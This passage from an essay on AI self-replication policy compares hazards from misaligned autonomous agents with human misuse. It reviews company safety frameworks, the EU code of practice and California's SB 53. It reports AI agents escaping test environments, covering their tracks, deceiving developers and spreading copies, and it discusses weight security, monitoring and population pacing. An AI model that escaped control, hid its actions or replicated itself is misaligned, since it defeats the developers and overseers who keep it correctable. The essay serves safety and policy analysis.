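Developers also have to assess a model for misalignment earlier than for misuse. When a model reaches the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls High, the company requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders, but safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model at large scale internally. A misaligned model could cause harm as soon as its developer gives it tools, before any criminal has the access needed to misuse it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly considers catastrophic harm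 from misalignment less likely in customers' use of its models than in Anthropic's own use. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so developers should assess a model for misalignment before anyone runs it as an agent, even if they never plan to sell it.

Early detection matters for both kinds of hazard, but delay does more harm when the hazard can copy itself. A gang that steals $10,000 a day will steal $100,000 in ten days and $300,000 in thirty. If 100 copies of an AI double in number every three days, there will be about 1,000 after ten days and 100,000 after thirty. Even without copying itself, an AI agent can do a lot before anybody notices. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute.

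In May 2026, METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from test environments, and some had tried to cover their tracks. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. The investigators would rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for whatever had encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. An investigation could therefore make the next model safer, but would be too slow to stop an outbreak that was already growing.

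Removal also has to be more thorough when AI can copy itself. If the police arrest 99% of the people running a type of scam, they prevent roughly 99% of the harm, but if defenders remove 99% of a population of AI copies that doubles every three days, and nothing else changes, the population will return to its old size in about 20 days. If the copies depended on each other to spread, defenders would only have to push the population below its Allee threshold, the size below which it shrinks on its own. Ecologists likewise try to eradicate an invasive species before it is established, and usually settle for containing it afterwards.

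### Precautions that work against both

Securing a model's weights protects them from thieves and also makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic's 2024 plan includes two measures that don't depend on whether the intruder is a person or an AI: requiring several people to approve access to the weights, and planting fake weights as bait.

Some precautions address both kinds of hazard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a plan to log all critical work on the company's AI systems and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, described as "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Securing a model's weights, however, doesn't help if they have been openly released.

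Fixing software flaws also works against both kinds of hazard. Network monitoring can too, because the suspicious traffic that experts described to Live Science would look much the same whether a criminal or an AI agent was moving the model.

| Precaution | Against an amplifier | Against an autonomous hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing and filtering harmful requests | Reduces the harm people can do | Misses harmful steps that nobody requested |
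| Tracing and punishing users | Reduces their effort | Can make people more careful beforehand, but does not stop a system that is loose |
| Assessment before release | Measures uplift | Has to cover unasked behaviour and growth, and come before internal use |
| Removal | Helps in proportion to how much people remove | May fail if a few copies remain |
| Securing weights and repairing software | Works against human intruders | Works against AI intruders too |

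Premise 4 is therefore partly right. The attack on Hugging Face used login details left exposed on the internet, and fixing that ordinary mistake would have blocked that route for a criminal or an AI agent. A government that spent its whole budget defending computers against criminals would also get some protection from escaped AI.

Managing only human-driven risks would not provide all the protection needed. Companies also have to isolate models during their own tests, watch for agents that no customer is using, and learn how growth depends on the number of copies. None of this is necessary if the only danger comes from malicious customers. Premise 4 is false if it means that managing human-driven risks is enough, though it would fairly describe where a poor country or a small company should start.

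### How the law sorts AI hazards

Two sets of rules that already apply to leading AI companies conflict with premise 4, since both cover misuse and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories with the most advanced models to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists self-replication among its possible sources.

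California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and what the model does. The harm has to be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
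- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Helping with a weapon is amplification, and evading control is close to self-direction. The category in between mixes the two. An agent that robs people unsupervised falls into it whether or not its owner wanted the robberies. This makes sense for a law about severe harm, but investigators can't use the category to determine whether arresting the owner would end the problem.

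SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must report loss of control of a model, and unauthorised access to its weights or theft of them, if either causes death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The last category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

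These definitions work better for sudden harms than for harms that grow gradually. Suppose a few hundred copies of an AI were spreading slowly across television boxes and had not yet hurt anyone. The developer might not have to report them until the outbreak was much larger, unless the model had deceived the developer along the way.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, companies' own frameworks also served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If companies leave a hazard out of their policies, lawmakers who draw on those policies may leave it out too.

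### Whether self-replication is still a threshold

Self-replication is no longer a threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework or the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. All three treat misuse and misalignment separately, so the companies still track whether an AI directs its own actions but give less attention to whether it can spread copies of itself.

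Anthropic has four thresholds. Two cover people using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, one for known weapons and another for novel ones. The third, for misaligned AI, covers systems that organisations rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner.

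The policy's introduction explains the 2026 rewrite as a response to competition. If one developer paused to improve its safety measures and the others carried on, the least careful companies could set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Competition is a reason to avoid promising a pause, but it doesn't explain why self-replication should no longer be a threshold.

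OpenAI made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a research category rather than a main one because it thought the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". A danger in a main category has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new since about 2021, and its harm has to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI lists moving replication into the main categories as a possible response.

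The argument about maturity was fair in April 2025, when researchers had mostly tested parts of the task. It is weaker now that Palisade Research and the researchers in Toronto have measured full cycles of copying, although no one has measured how long copies survive against a professional security team. OpenAI's definition also excludes replication that relies on abilities in its main categories, such as hacking, so a model that spread by breaking into well-defended computers should come under the rules for hacking.

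Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The September 2025 version has thresholds for misuse, AI research and, more tentatively, the reasoning a model would need to undermine human control.

These policies could miss a small replicator like the one Zhou and Freeman warned about in October 2026. A model running on television boxes might be useless for making weapons or automating research, and no organisation would be relying on it, so it might not cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds. It might not reach OpenAI's hacking threshold either, because that refers to "reasonably hardened targets" and to finding and exploiting flaws automatically, while many cheap devices are barely protected.

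The dates only partly support the accusation in Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* that Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their rules almost exactly as their models improved. Anthropic first downgraded self-replication in October 2024 and OpenAI did so in April 2025, both before the release of the model that scored 6%. Only Anthropic's February 2026 change came while scores were rising. It is still fair to ask why neither company restored the threshold after seeing the later results.

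The same article suggests that governments require developers to publish replication tests for every model above a certain size. It also recommends independent verification, which would be valuable. But the size threshold could exempt the models best suited to spreading, because small models can run on far more machines.

### Raising the number of agents in steps

Crawley and Tanaka propose two precautions that have no equivalent in fraud prevention. "Ecological red teaming" means testing whether a group of agents could add to its own numbers, while "population pacing" means increasing the number of agents gradually and measuring how their abilities change. Developers would estimate the critical population size, keep deployments below it, and repeat the work for each new generation of models, since more capable agents may be able to start multiplying in smaller groups. Crawley and Tanaka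 see this as a companion to Dario Amodei's proposal to slow the growth of AI's capabilities.

In the main example, 16 copies succeed 10% of the time and growth requires 20%. A laboratory that kept doubling the group would see success rates of about 12% with 32 copies, 14% with 64, 16% with 128 and 18% with 256. It could then predict that the threshold was below 512 copies and stop before reaching it.

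These differences would be expensive to measure. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 12% one takes more than 3,000 attempts with each group size. Distinguishing 10% from 18% takes about 270 attempts with each, but every attempt by the larger group involves 256 agents. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge the expense but still want developers to run such tests before deploying groups of a new size. They cite some evidence that performance keeps improving as groups grow: a study in which success on software tasks rose with the number of agents up to 1,024.

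The tests could also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents escaped from computers that should have had no internet access, and a test of whether 1,000 agents can spread would give them a reason to try. Gain-of-function research has the same problem, because scientists may have to create the thing they fear to study it. Pacing also depends on someone controlling the number of agents. A developer can do this for a closed model, but nobody can stop a criminal with enough hardware from starting 1,000 copies of an open-weight model at once.

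Even so, gradually increasing the number of agents seems worthwhile for closed models, because a company that plans to run 10,000 agents will have to pay for them anyway. It could start with 100 and look for unexpected cooperation among them before adding more.

### Preparing for replicators that stay

ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that, in case prevention fails, Anthropic wants people to make their systems harder for AI replicators to enter and to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay".

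Organisations were still removing the Conficker worm after ten years, and AI copies might be similarly hard to clear. Preparing for them could mean making sure that important services keep working when thousands of hijacked devices flood them with traffic, and that network companies can cut off infected devices quickly. Manufacturers could keep fixing security flaws in cheap devices for as long as people use them. They now have little reason to, because the owner of a hijacked television box may notice only that it has become slow, while the harm falls on somebody else.

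Little of this preparation would be wasted if an outbreak never happened, since most of it would also help against ordinary botnets. The danger is that people might assume the problem will inevitably become permanent and give up on removing the copies while they still could. An outbreak of 500 copies calls for a very different response from one of 500,000, and people would need to decide beforehand who would find and remove the 500.

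### The cost of being wrong

Strict screening will block some harmless systems, because even a fairly accurate test can produce many false alarms when real dangers are rare. Australia's weed assessors are familiar with this problem. If a developer delays a harmless model, its customers lose the model's benefits, which might include useful medical research or better defences against hackers, and the company loses ground to rivals.

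If a delay would prevent a system from starting an irreversible outbreak, it is worthwhile when the chance of the outbreak multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of the delay. For example, if the delay costs $500 million and the outbreak would cost $100 billion, the developer should wait if the chance of an outbreak is above 0.5%. Nobody can currently estimate that chance so precisely, so reasonable people could disagree about any particular model. But a delay also gives researchers time to improve the estimate, and the company can end the delay at any time.

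Waiting until after release to address problems is riskier when a system cannot be withdrawn. A company can usually withdraw a closed model, so a mistaken release may be fairly easy to correct, but it cannot withdraw published weights or copies that have already spread. Screening should therefore be strictest before someone publishes the weights of a model that can copy itself, and before anyone runs large groups of capable agents that can reach the internet.

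Some decisions have to come before the evidence is complete. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected "from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The announcement could turn out to be a false alarm, but a company that waited until it was sure might have less time to prepare.

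The harder problem is that one developer can bear the burden of caution without getting the benefit. Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, according to GovAI. Under the current version, it commits to delaying a highly capable model for safety if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, and the commitment lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead. Britain had a similar problem with the harlequin ladybird, which flew in from countries that had already released it.
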